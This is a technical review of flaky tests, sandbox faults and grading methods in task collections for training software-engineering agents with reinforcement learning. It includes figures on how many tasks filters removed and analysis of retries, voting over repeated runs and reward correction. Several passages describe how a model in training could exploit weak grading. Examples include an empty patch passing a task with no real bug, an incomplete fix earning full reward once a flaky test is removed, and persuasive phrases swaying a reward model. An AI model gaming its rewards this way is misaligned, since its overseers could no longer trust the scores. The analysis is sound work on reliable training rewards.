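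For the original SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues applied the before-and-after conditions described at the start. They also recorded the exact version of every installed package. Recording versions protects a task against later changes to those packages, but not against a test whose result varies between runs in the same environment.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, used AI agents to build the environments and tests for Scale-SWE, a collection of 100,000 Python tasks. The fail-to-pass tests had to fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch, while the pass-to-pass tests had to pass on both. The researchers fixed the order of the tests to keep order-dependent ones stable. Four doctoral students then checked 100 random tasks and judged 94 valid.

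In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule for OpenSWE, a set of 45,320 Python tasks. They ran each grading script once with only the new tests added and once with the full fix. They gave each container four processor cores and up to 24 GB of memory to keep gradings from competing for resources. An AI agent also read the logs of passing tasks to catch grading scripts with a hard-coded success code.

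In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) inserted bugs into working projects and kept each bug that made at least one previously passing test fail. About half of the candidate bugs did, which gave 50,137 tasks. They also discarded any candidate whose tests took more than two minutes.

With this method, a flaky test can make a harmless edit look like a bug. Suppose a project has one flaky test that fails 2% of the time, and 500 of 1,000 candidate edits are harmless. About ten of the harmless edits will seem to break the test, so about 2% of the project's tasks will contain no bug, and an empty patch would solve them nearly every time.

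None of these five accounts of validation reports what share of tasks was lost to flakiness. Two other teams did repeat their runs. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) ran the tests several times with each reference patch and dropped every problem that did not pass consistently. For SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues required three matching runs and reported how many tasks this removed.

### What later filters removed

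*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* gives the clearest figures for tasks not previously filtered for instability. Its method returns to an earlier point in a model's attempt and tries a different action, which works properly only if the environment behaves the same way each time. The researchers therefore ran each reference patch three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and test orders, and discarded tasks whose results differed. This removed 166 SWE-Gym tasks and 9.4% of SWE-rebench candidates.

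Prime Intellect used a longer procedure to check public collections before offering them for training:

1. Run the tests several times without any edit, and drop tasks that already count as solved.
2. Apply the reference patch in a fresh sandbox and run the tests, retrying failures up to ten times.
3. Repeat the check with the reference patch in an independent second pass, to catch unstable tasks.
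4. Investigate failures with a tool that can run commands inside a task's sandbox, and correct the set-up or grading where possible.
5. Publish the remaining tasks together with a list of the ones removed.

The company applied this to five collections. *R2E-Gym* (2025) builds its tasks from commits (recorded code changes) in ten Python projects. SWE-Lego and Scale-SWE use real pull requests. Multi-SWE covers seven programming languages, and SWE-rebench V2 covers 20.

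Two more teams checked task collections before using them. Fu and colleagues removed the SWE-rebench tasks whose reference patches failed to run on their own system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, checked TMax, a collection of tasks that the model works on by typing commands in a terminal. Each TMax task includes a test that checks whether its environment starts in the right state.

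| Collection, and who filtered it | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share dropped | Runs and acceptance rule | What the dropped tasks had wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* | 2,438 | 2,272 | 6.8% | Three runs with different seeds and test orders; results must match | Mostly tests that relied on set order, hash seeds or time zones |
| SWE-rebench, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* | not given | not given | 9.4% | Same | Unstable results, causes not given |
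| SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues | 33,049 | 32,079 | 2.9% | Three runs; results must match | Unstable results, causes not given |
| R2E-Gym, Prime Intellect | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% | Reference patch must pass, with up to ten retries | Mostly tests sensitive to the network or timing |
| SWE-Lego, Prime Intellect | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% | Same | Not given |
| Scale-SWE, Prime Intellect | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% | The general procedure above | Not given |
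| Multi-SWE, Prime Intellect | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% | Reference patch must pass in two passes; empty patch must fail | Failing reference patches and tasks already solved, split not given |
| SWE-rebench V2, Prime Intellect | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80.4% | Reference patch must pass in two independent passes | Broken images across whole languages, and flaky tests, split not given |
| SWE-rebench, Fu and colleagues | about 21,300 | about 18,800 | about 12% | Reference patch must work; number of runs not given | Reference patch failed on the new system |
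| TMax, Li and colleagues | 14,601 | about 13,600 | 6.9% | Environment must start and pass its initial test; retries for infrastructure errors | Permanent faults; 5.9% of all tasks failed their own initial test |

(Prime Intellect also offers 36,884 tasks from OpenSWE and 83,519 from SWE-smith, fewer than the 45,320 and 88,130 it gives as their published sizes. It doesn't explain the difference, so the table leaves them out.)

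### How much of this is flakiness?

The filters in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* and SWE-rebench V2 compared repeated runs, so the 2.9% to 9.4% of tasks they discarded had unstable results. But some of those tasks might have given steady rewards in training. Most of the 166 SWE-Gym tasks depended on the order of items in a set, hash seeds or time zones, and a grader that keeps all of these fixed might never trigger the instability.

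Most of the 166 tasks probably depended on conditions that the stricter filter had deliberately changed. When Yan and colleagues repeatedly graded 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks in one standard configuration, the verdicts disagreed for only seven (0.3%), compared with 6.8% under the stricter filter. The two teams used different sandboxes, and the stricter filter may have compared individual tests where Yan and colleagues compared verdicts, but these differences probably don't explain most of a more than 20-fold gap.

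Prime Intellect dropped 56 tasks from R2E-Gym. A flaky test would have to fail about 74% of the time to have even a 5% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, so the tests that failed every retry were probably environment-dependent and failed almost every time on the company's system. Prime Intellect's second passes may also have removed some tests that failed less often.

Ordinary flakiness can't account for most of the 80.4% of SWE-rebench V2 tasks that Prime Intellect dropped. Badertdinov and colleagues had already removed the 970 unstable tasks, so all 25,804 dropped tasks had given matching results in three earlier runs. Prime Intellect dropped whole languages because their images didn't work, then removed flaky tasks from the rest. It gives no count for either step in its announcement, but it publishes the list of dropped tasks, so others could work out the split.

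The loss from Scale-SWE is harder to interpret. Prime Intellect dropped 14.8% of the 20,181 released tasks, but Zhao and colleagues' audit found six invalid tasks out of 100, which puts the share for the full collection between about 2% and 13% with 95% confidence. The audit covered problem descriptions as well as tests, so it should have found more faults than a check of the tests alone. The released tasks may have been worse than average, or some may have worked on the builders' system but failed on Prime Intellect's.

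None of the 6.9% of TMax tasks that Li and colleagues marked as invalid should count as flaky, because they marked only permanent failures and retried infrastructure errors separately. Prime Intellect reports that all 14,600 TMax sandboxes started and completed their set-up. Both results can be correct if Prime Intellect checked only the set-up, because a sandbox can start without errors and still be in the wrong state for the task.

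Fu and colleagues' loss of SWE-rebench tasks is also evidence about moving tasks between systems more than about flakiness. About 12% of the tasks failed on their system, compared with the 9.4% that gave unstable results in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*. Some tasks may be in both groups, so the two shares can't be added.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table does not show that R2E-Gym has more reliable tests than SWE-Gym, or that SWE-rebench V2 is the worst collection.

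Some collections had their worst tasks removed before Prime Intellect received them. SWE-rebench V2, for example, had already passed a three-run filter. Prime Intellect calls the 4,432 SWE-Lego tasks "resolved", which probably means a model had already solved them. If so, few of them could have had tests that always fail, which may explain why the company dropped only 2.5% of them.

The share of tasks discarded also depends on the number and kind of runs. A filter with 50 runs, such as the one Golubev and colleagues used, would remove more tasks from the same collection than a three-run filter. Prime Intellect's ten retries reduce the number removed. Shuffling the tests exposes order-dependent ones, which may be one reason the filter in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* removed a larger share than the one for SWE-rebench V2.

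If one unstable result is enough to drop a task, tasks with more tests are more likely to be dropped. SWE-Gym tasks have 761 tests on average, while the median Scale-SWE task has 72. If one test in 10,000 were unstable, independently of the others, such a filter would drop about 7% of tasks with 761 tests, but only 0.7% of tasks with 72.

In practice the tests aren't independent, because tasks from the same project share most of them. Of the 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks, 737 come from pandas, a library for working with data tables. A single unstable pandas test could remove hundreds of tasks, and fixing it could bring them all back. The researchers don't report how many of the 166 dropped tasks came from each of the 11 projects.

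A fault in reading the results can also look like a flaky test. Badertdinov and colleagues noticed that some test programs, for example in Scala, print test names and results in a form that varies between runs. A program that reads this output may report different results for identical test runs. They used structured report files where they could to avoid this. A team that reads the printed output instead might discard good tasks as flaky.

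Nearly all these filters ran tests only on the reference patch or an empty patch, so they can miss tests that are flaky with a model's patch. Flakiness can also depend on the system. In *Large Language Monkeys*, one task from the astronomy library Astropy was flaky for the benchmark's developers but not for the researchers, who suspected that the images contained different package versions.

A three-run filter will probably discard roughly 3% to 9% of tasks from a collection that nobody has checked for stability, but this estimate rests on only three measurements. A team that moves tasks to a new system will probably lose more, and the table gives no typical figure for that loss.

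### What discarding costs

If only a few percent of the tasks are discarded, the reduction in quantity probably has little effect on scores. Fu and colleagues found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, with no sign of levelling off. If the same is true of the number of tasks, each doubling adds about the same number of points. Dropping 6.8% of the tasks would then lose about a tenth of the gain from one doubling, while dropping 80.4% would lose the gain from more than two doublings.

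A comparison of three task collections, which differ in many ways, suggests that a filter could do more harm by changing the mix of tasks than by reducing their number. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on successful attempts at tasks from each collection. The model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified after training on SWE-Gym, 54.6% after training on SWE-smith, which has about 20 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym, and 64.0% after training on Scale-SWE.

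The R2E-Gym filter changed the mix of tasks. Most of the 56 dropped tasks came from aiohttp and Tornado, two Python libraries for programs that handle many network connections at once. Prime Intellect doesn't say how many tasks these libraries supplied in total. If they supplied a fifth of the collection, or about 916 tasks, and 45 of the 56 dropped tasks, they would have lost 4.9% of their tasks, while the other eight projects lost 0.3%.

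Even in this example, 95% of the aiohttp and Tornado tasks remain, but the losses are probably uneven within each library too. A task about parsing a web address can have stable tests, while one about closing a connection after a timeout needs a test that involves waiting. A filter would tend to keep the first kind and remove the second, so a model would get less practice at the code that is hardest to test.

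Some projects are excluded before anyone looks for flakiness. Badertdinov and colleagues include only projects that fit in a single container, which excludes many systems that need a separate database or several services. Yang and colleagues' two-minute limit excludes projects with slow test suites. The stability filter for SWE-rebench V2 then left 84 of its 3,701 repositories with no tasks. The researchers don't say what kind of software those repositories contained.

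No study described here has measured how this selection affects a trained model. Badertdinov and colleagues did not train a model on their tasks, and they list a direct comparison of filtered and unfiltered training as future work. The harm from discarding networked code and the benefit of removing flaky tasks are therefore both plausible but unproven.

Running the tests many times can also waste good tasks if a single inconsistent result is enough to remove a task. If a test rejects one correct patch in 1,000, the task is still almost as useful as a stable one, but a 1,000-run filter would discard it 63% of the time. It would be better to estimate how often each task's tests reject a correct patch and discard only the tasks above a set limit.

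Filtering by difficulty can instead favour flaky tasks. To choose training examples from OpenSWE, Fu and colleagues had a model attempt each task four times and used only tasks that it solved once or twice. If a task is so easy that all four patches are correct, stable tests pass them all and the filter removes the task. But if a flaky test rejects a correct patch half the time, the task looks harder than it is and has a 62.5% chance of being kept. If the test rejects a correct patch 10% of the time, the chance is about 5%.

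Fu and colleagues trained their model to imitate the successful attempts, so wrongly rejecting some attempts did little direct harm. In reinforcement learning, the same tasks would keep producing wrong rewards. A team that selects tasks of medium difficulty therefore has more reason to check them for flakiness.

### Dropping the flaky test instead of the task

A team can often keep a task by removing only its unstable tests. *SWE-Milestone* does this, while the developers of *SWE-Bench Pro* dropped the whole problem if its tests didn't pass consistently. (They did remove individual tests, but only after human reviewers judged them irrelevant to the task.)

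Whether removing a test is safe depends largely on what it checks. The median Scale-SWE task has 68 pass-to-pass tests, which check existing behaviour, and two fail-to-pass tests, which check the fix. The suite can still detect most kinds of damage to existing behaviour after losing one pass-to-pass test, but removing one fail-to-pass test eliminates half of the tests for the fix.

Suppose a program should close its connection and then try again when a server doesn't respond. One fail-to-pass test checks that it closes the connection. The other checks that it tries again, and is flaky because it depends on timing. If the team removes the flaky test, a patch that closes the connection but never tries again will get the full reward.

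Suppose that 30% of the model's patches are correct, 20% only close the connection, and 50% do neither. The flaky test wrongly fails 5% of the time but always rejects a patch that doesn't try again:

| | False negative rate | False positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaky test | 5% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Remove it | 0 | 29% | 0.71 |

Removing the test makes the reward repeatable but less accurate. It replaces a random error with a systematic one, so the model can learn to write the incomplete fix.

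The calculation gives a different result for most pass-to-pass tests. If a flaky one rejects 5% of correct patches, and only 1% of incorrect patches would get through without it, removing it raises J from 0.95 to 0.99. This assumes that other tests cover most of the same behaviour. Flaky tests often fail in clusters, so a team that removes every unstable test may remove all the tests of one feature, such as logging in. A patch could then break that feature without losing any reward.

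If a task's only fail-to-pass test is flaky, removing it leaves nothing to check the fix, and an empty patch would pass. The team then has to repair the test, write another one or drop the task.

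## What can be done besides discarding tasks, and does it help?

A team can make grading more repeatable, handle failed gradings more carefully, grade each patch several times, or adjust rewards for known error rates. Each can reduce wrong rewards, but whether they improve the trained model is much less certain. In one controlled comparison, the model trained with extra checks scored 2.3 percentage points lower.

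### Making grading repeatable

The simplest remedy is to keep conditions the same for each grading, starting with the image. People usually refer to an image by a tag, a name that the image's owner can later move to a different image. A digest is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, so it always refers to the same files. Yan and colleagues used digests in all their training runs, so the model worked in the same image as the tests. A digest doesn't keep an image available, though. In some earlier runs at Amazon, a base image had expired from the server that stored it, and no sandbox could start until the team rebuilt it.

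The hash seed, time zone and test order are set when the tests run, not in the container image, so the grader has to set them. It should use the same values in validation and training. If a test passes only with some hash seeds, validating it with the seed used in training shows whether it passes there.

Installed packages can change too. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* sent all package downloads through a mirror, a local copy of the package server frozen when each task was admitted. The same installation command therefore fetches identical files months later. Unlike the cache of Go packages described earlier, a mirror can also supply packages that the reference patch doesn't use, if it holds them.

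For the few tasks whose tests contact a website, the researchers recorded every request and reply while testing the reference patch, then played the replies back during training. The playback matches requests by method, address and content. If nothing matches, the system reports an error and the researchers exclude the task. This removes the dependence on a live website, but the playback can fail for a correct patch that makes a slightly different request, such as one that adds a language setting to the address.

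Another option is to put everything the tests need into the image, as Du and colleagues did for tasks whose graders had relied on the network. In 50 paired measurements, the median grading time was 3.8 seconds with the packaged tools and 2.7 seconds without them. The team kept the packaged tools because they made the rewards reproducible.

These measures don't remove all variation. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* mentions tests that search for files by pattern and depend on the order in which the file system lists them. The paper reports keeping those tasks and accepting the noise.

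Declared settings sometimes don't take effect, as with Amazon's sandboxes that had the wrong memory limit. Yan and colleagues therefore run a short check inside each grading sandbox before the tests start. It compares the network access, processor and memory limits, user, time limit, hash seed and time zone with the declared values. When they deliberately declared a wrong time limit and a wrong hash seed in 240 new sandboxes, the check refused all 240. It can't detect differences in anything undeclared, such as whatever caused the unexplained Django failures on Ding and colleagues' second machine.

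### New sandboxes or reused ones

A sandbox that has graded one patch may still contain files, packages or running programs from it, and these can change the next verdict. Starting a new sandbox for each grading run avoids this but takes longer. In Amazon's measurements, the median start took 4.1 seconds if the machine already had the image and 17.4 seconds if the image had to be downloaded.

A simple way to reuse a sandbox is to restore the project's files with Git, but this doesn't undo changes outside the project, such as an installed package or a background process. Yan and colleagues built a more thorough method called checked reuse. Before the first grading, it records the state of the project, installed packages, system and home directories, environment variables, time zone and running processes. After each grading, it restores that state, or deletes the sandbox if it can't.

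The researchers tested a plain Git reset and checked reuse with 787 gradings each, on 86 tasks, after planting leftovers in some of the sandboxes. The Git reset gave 64 wrong outcomes, 60 of them right after leftovers were planted, and checked reuse gave none. The test is good evidence that checked reuse removes such leftovers, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary patches leave them behind. Even with no errors on 86 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the share of tasks where checked reuse gives wrong outcomes is 3.4%.

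Leftovers from earlier use of a sandbox seem to have rarely affected verdicts. During three pairs of training runs, the researchers compared verdicts from reused sandboxes with second gradings of the same patches, and 3,642 of 3,646 agreed. Three of the four mismatches came from a single sandbox with an unexplained fault in its test program, which restoring the sandbox to its original state couldn't repair if the fault was there from the start. The other mismatch came from a flaky test.

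To catch faulty sandboxes, the team retires any sandbox whose verdict differs from an earlier one for the same patch and tests. Flaky tests can also trigger this rule. In a replay of 69,812 gradings, the rule removed two of the three faulty sandboxes early, along with three healthy ones.

Checked reuse reduced the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29%, but reused sandboxes sit idle between gradings. When the researchers replayed eight recorded workloads, creating a new sandbox for each grading used the fewest sandbox-hours. New sandboxes are therefore safer and often cheaper, and they are Amazon's default.

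### When a grading gives no valid verdict

Sandboxes will still sometimes crash before a rollout gets a verdict. The training program can then score the rollout 0, leave it out, grade the patch again, or have the model make a new attempt.

Suppose four of eight solutions are correct, and a crash interrupts the grading of one correct solution. These are the GRPO advantages under three of the options:

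| What the training program does | Interrupted solution | Other three correct solutions | Four incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Leaves it out | no update | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| Grades it again, successfully | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Leaving out the interrupted rollout loses one example but doesn't teach the model anything false. The benefit is larger if all eight solutions are correct. Scoring the interrupted one 0 would then penalise it heavily, as a flaky rejection does, while leaving it out correctly produces no update. The program must leave the rollout out of the group's average as well as the update. Otherwise, the 0 lowers the average and gives each of the other seven solutions an undeserved advantage of +0.38.

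Grading the same attempt again is usually the best first step because it takes much less time than making a new one. Du and colleagues timed 3,699 attempts and found that the whole attempt took 920 seconds on average and the tests took 36.

Three teams use somewhat different rules:

- Yan and colleagues grade the patch again and, if that doesn't produce a verdict, draw a new attempt.
- Du and colleagues leave the rollout out of both the group's average and the update. They keep the verdict if the model merely reached its limit on turns or tokens.
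- Li and colleagues drop the attempt before training and record a reason, for example that the environment failed its own initial test.

These rules apply only to failures that the program recognises. If a test fails because a web service was slow, its log may look like any other failed test's, and the patch scores 0.

Leaving failures out can also make training favour a worse method when the model's own choices cause the failures. Suppose a model can solve a task with either of two methods. The first never crashes and is correct 80% of the time. The second runs out of memory half the time and is correct whenever it finishes. If the program leaves out the crashes, the second method appears to succeed every time, so training favours it, although it works in only half of its attempts. If crashes score 0, training favours the first method.

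The right result depends on why the memory ran out. The model should lose reward if its solution wastes memory, but not if the sandbox had less memory than the task specifies. A team can get some idea of the cause by grading the reference patch in the same kind of sandbox at about the same time. If that crashes too, the sandbox is probably at fault. Retries can also excuse a faulty patch, because one that crashes the test program half the time has an 87.5% chance of finishing at least once in three tries.

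Evaluation scores also need to be corrected for faults. Du and colleagues started four training runs from the same model, so the initial scores should have been nearly equal. They differed by up to 2.4 points when attempts lost to faults scored 0, but by no more than 0.8 points when the researchers counted only the tasks that had run. Across the four runs, this correction changed scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points, as much as many published improvements.

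Some grading faults look like the model's mistakes. In some of Amazon's tasks, the image already contained edits to the project's files. The extracted patch included those edits, so it wouldn't apply to a second copy of the same image. Yan and colleagues' grader now undoes the image's edits and tries again. In a short training run, 165 of 640 gradings needed this step, all on six tasks. The model solved those tasks in 72 of 168 attempts, so at least 69 successful patches would otherwise have scored 0.

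### Grading each patch more than once

Retries deal with missing verdicts. To reduce the number of wrong ones, a team can grade each patch three times and take the majority. If each run gives the wrong verdict with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

With an error rate of 10%, this is 2.8%. Other rules for combining three runs make one kind of error rarer and the other more common. The next table assumes that each run rejects a correct patch 10% of the time and accepts an ordinary wrong patch 1% of the time. The last column is for a patch that introduces a race condition and passes four runs out of five:

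| Rule | Correct patch rejected | Ordinary wrong patch accepted | Patch with a race condition accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 10% | 1% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 89.6% |
| At least one pass in three | 0.1% | 3.0% | 99.2% |
| Three passes in three | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 51.2% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated test runs reduces both false positives and false negatives on patches that behave consistently, but it accepts more patches with intermittent bugs. Accepting a patch if any run passes almost eliminates false negatives but triples false positives. No rule is best for correct patches, consistently wrong patches and patches with intermittent bugs alike, because repeated runs show only a patch's usual result, and a patch with an intermittent bug usually passes even though it should be rejected.

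The table also applies only when the errors are independent, so it doesn't cover outages or missing packages, which can make all three runs fail.

When every solution in a GRPO group is correct, averaging the three verdicts gives a worse reward than taking a majority vote, although the average keeps more information. If each run rejects a correct patch 10% of the time, about 57% of groups of eight correct solutions get mixed rewards when each solution is graded once. A majority vote lowers this to 20%, but an average raises it to 92%, because one failure in 24 runs is enough to make the rewards unequal. GRPO then scales up even a small difference.

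How much repeated grading costs depends on how long the tests take. In controlled runs with one test run per patch, Yan and colleagues found that tests took 8–11% of the time for each training step. In a production campaign that used up to two test runs, the share was 38%. Some of that campaign's training runs also repeated the tests just before the model learned from the results. There, tests took 56.5% of the time, and the repeats alone accounted for 41.5 percentage points. (These figures cover only the tests that held up the next step. The campaign and the controlled runs also differed in other ways, so the extra test run may not explain the whole gap between them.)

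Tests took a smaller share of the time in Du and colleagues' system, at 3.9% of the average attempt. Running them twice more in sequence would have lengthened the average attempt by about 8%. The median test run took four seconds, but 1% took more than 15 minutes, and running those three times would cause much longer delays. Doing all three runs in parallel avoids most of the delay but needs more sandboxes.

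Another option, which needs fewer test runs, is to recheck only the verdicts that matter most. GRPO gives the largest advantages to a single pass or a single failure in a group, and on very hard or very easy tasks those are also the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Suppose the training program reruns the tests only when exactly one of eight solutions has failed, and accepts that solution if it now passes. With eight correct solutions and a 10% rejection rate, this lowers the share of groups with mixed rewards from 57% to about 23%. That is nearly as good as a majority vote and adds an average of only 0.4 test runs per group, whereas a vote that stops after two matching verdicts would add more than nine. However, rerunning the tests also gives a solution with an intermittent bug a second chance to pass.

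These are calculations, not training results. The closest experiment is in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, whose method compares each attempt with alternatives that branch off from it. The researchers replaced the output of some replayed steps with output recorded in other runs, then compared one alternative per decision with the average of two:

| Share of replayed steps altered | One alternative | Average of two |
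|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

Averaging raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by 0.6 percentage points at the highest noise level, but also by 0.4 points with no added noise. At most 0.2 points of the gain can therefore come from cancelling noise, and with one training run per setting, even that could be chance. The two alternatives were also different attempts at the task, whereas repeated grading would test the same patch twice.

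### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If a team knows how often its tests are wrong, it can adjust the rewards so that they are correct on average. El Mansouri and colleagues did this by adapting a method for training on mislabelled data.

A correct solution has an average reward of 1 − FNR, which equals FPR + J, and an incorrect solution has an average reward of FPR. Subtracting FPR from both gives J and 0, and dividing by J gives 1 and 0. The corrected reward is therefore

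r̂ = (r − FPR) / J

For example, with false positive and false negative rates of 10% each, J is 0.8. The reward for a pass becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125 and the reward for a failure becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.8 = −0.125. A correct solution passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. For an incorrect solution, the average is 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.

In ordinary GRPO, this correction has no effect. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the subtraction of FPR, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the division by J. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. If m is the mean of the corrected rewards in the group, the estimated variance is

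Var(r̂) − [m × FNR × (1 − FNR) + (1 − m) × FPR × (1 − FPR)] / J²

The term in brackets is the variance caused by errors. If half the solutions pass in the example above, Var(r̂) is 0.39 and errors account for 0.14 of it, which leaves 0.25. The advantage of a passing solution rises from +1.00 to +1.25, which makes up for the signal the errors removed.

The correction restores the average size of the updates, but it also enlarges wrong updates because it doesn't identify which rewards are wrong. For example, suppose a flaky test rejects one of eight correct solutions, with a false negative rate of 10% and no false positives. Ordinary GRPO gives the rejected solution an advantage of −2.47 (using the sample standard deviation, as this method does), while the corrected version gives it −4.52.

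In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. If all tasks share the same error rates, this gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty and, depending on the optimiser, acts like a higher learning rate. A team could make either change directly, without estimating error rates.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction with Dr. GRPO on rewards from learned reward models, which are neural networks that judge an answer by reading it. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and put mistakes into half of the correct answers. They then counted how often each reward model misjudged the two kinds. For the mathematics problems, this gave 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers, enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. These are the results:

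| Trained model | Reward model | FPR | FNR | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM (mathematics) | 21.6% | 32.4% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM (mathematics) | 21.6% | 32.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM (mathematics) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM (mathematics) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
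| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 53% | 23.3% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 53% | 23.3% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gains were 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 points in code. With artificial random errors at J = 0.7, the correction raised the accuracy of the five small models described earlier by 0.7 to 11.2 points.

Removing the effect of errors may not explain all of this. One of the corrected models, Llama-3.2-1B, reached 71.0% at J = 0.7, although it had reached only 65.7% with error-free rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also helps the model generalise. Another possibility is that the model benefited from larger updates, whatever their cause.

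The other reason is chance. The researchers also tried the correction in GRPO without changing the divisor, which by their own analysis should not affect training. Accuracy changed by −3.7, −0.3 and +0.8 points in three comparisons. If those differences are due to chance, many of the gains in the table could be too.

For flaky tests, the correction would usually change little. The earlier estimate for SWE-bench Lite put the overall false negative rate at about 1.1%, so the correction would enlarge the updates by about 1%. For a task whose tests reject 9.6% of correct patches, it would enlarge them by 11%. A team could estimate that task's false negative rate by grading the reference patch many times, if the model's own patches behave similarly. The false positive rate is harder to estimate because it requires a set of patches known to be wrong. The correction also assumes that errors are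 random, so it can't restore the reward for correct solutions that always fail because they are too slow for a time limit.

### Reward models that don't run tests

A reward model that only reads a patch isn't affected by slow machines, missing packages or network outages. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that a corrected reward model could save the cost of running code in sandboxes. But its own errors can be far more common than flaky failures. RM-Mistral-7B accepted 53% of the incorrect programs, which gives a J of only 0.24. By comparison, five independent tests that each wrongly fail 2% of the time leave J at about 0.90 if the suite makes no other errors. The incorrect programs were made by adding bugs to correct ones, and these bugs may be harder to spot than a model's typical mistakes. A reward model built for software repair may also do much better.

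A reward model's errors are also more likely to be systematic. El Mansouri and colleagues cite evidence that a persuasive phrase can lead a language model to accept a wrong answer. A model in training could learn to write such phrases, but it can't learn to trigger a purely random test failure.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* recommends using a model of this kind alongside the tests and gives SWE-RM, a reward model for software patches, as an example. One way to combine them would be to rerun the tests whenever their verdicts differ. The reward would still come from running the code, and the extra test runs would go to the most doubtful verdicts.

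### Does cleaner grading produce a better model?

Yan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison that comes close to this question. They fixed the design, the analysis and the rules for stopping before the first run, so they couldn't choose a favourable measure afterwards. They trained the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in six pairs of runs, each with 150 training steps. One run in each pair used Amazon's original grading system, and the other used a package of three changes:

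- A check of each task with the reference patch and an empty patch removed three of the 89 training tasks.
- Grading took place in a pool of reused sandboxes with state checks, instead of in new sandboxes.
- The pooled sandboxes required a password-like token, so that other programs on the cluster couldn't interfere with them.

After training, each model attempted 112 other tasks eight times, and the researchers graded all the patches in new sandboxes:

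| Pair | Solved with the package | Solved without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 48.1% | −5.25 |
| 2 | 47.2% | 47.2% | 0.00 |
| 3 | 51.1% | 52.2% | −1.12 |
| 4 | 44.9% | 48.1% | −3.24 |
| 5 | 45.3% | 47.7% | −2.34 |
| 6 | 45.3% | 47.3% | −2.01 |
| Average | 46.1% | 48.4% | −2.33 |

The model trained with the package scored lower in five pairs and the same in one. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −4.22 to −0.43 points. This is moderate evidence of a real loss. A test that makes fewer assumptions gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest it can give with five non-zero differences, and the interval included zero when the researchers used only the first five pairs.

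Because the three changes were made together, the experiment can't show which one lowered the score, though wrong verdicts from reused sandboxes are an unlikely cause. The researchers graded every patch from a reused sandbox again in a new one and report only four mismatches, which involved flaky tests.

Delays are more plausible. The pool held at most 32 sandboxes and refilled slowly, so 50.9% of gradings had to wait for a new one, for a median of 38.6 seconds. Training continued while other attempts were still running, so the delays could have changed which attempts the model learned from and when.

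The loss of three tasks may also have mattered. They supplied only 2.5% of the graded rewards in the runs without the package, however, and it is hard to see how so few rewards could account for a difference of 2.3 points. Two of the three were the Django tasks whose tests accept an empty patch. When the researchers checked those two in another set of runs with stricter tests, only 19–23% of the passes were wrong. Most of the rewards for passing were therefore deserved, and removing the tasks took away some useful practice along with the errors.

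The comparison provides very little evidence about flaky tests in particular. The three tasks failed their checks because their tests accepted an empty patch or because the sandbox blocked the network. The package's filter for unstable results was weak, since it required only that the reference patch pass twice and the empty patch fail twice. With a test that fails 10% of the time, the reference patch would still pass both runs 81% of the time. The comparison does show that a change meant to make rewards more trustworthy can have side effects large enough to hide any benefit.

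Training collapses fell sharply after repairs to KAT-Coder-V2.5's sandboxes, but there was no control run to show whether the repairs caused the drop. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, every training method in the main comparison used the filtered tasks, so the scores don't measure the filter's effect.

Du and colleagues compared selected tasks with a random sample, using four sets of 951 tasks each. They selected tasks that another model solved one to three times in four attempts. A model trained on the full difficulty range of the selected tasks averaged 67.1% on the validation tasks, and models trained on only the upper or lower half of that range averaged 67.0% and 64.0%, respectively. A model trained on the random sample ended where it had started. However, in the unselected collection, the model used for selection never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%. Such tasks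 rarely give mixed rewards, so the random sample would have taught the model little even if every test were reliable. Some of the tasks that were never solved may have had broken tests, but the experiment doesn't separate those from tasks that were too hard.

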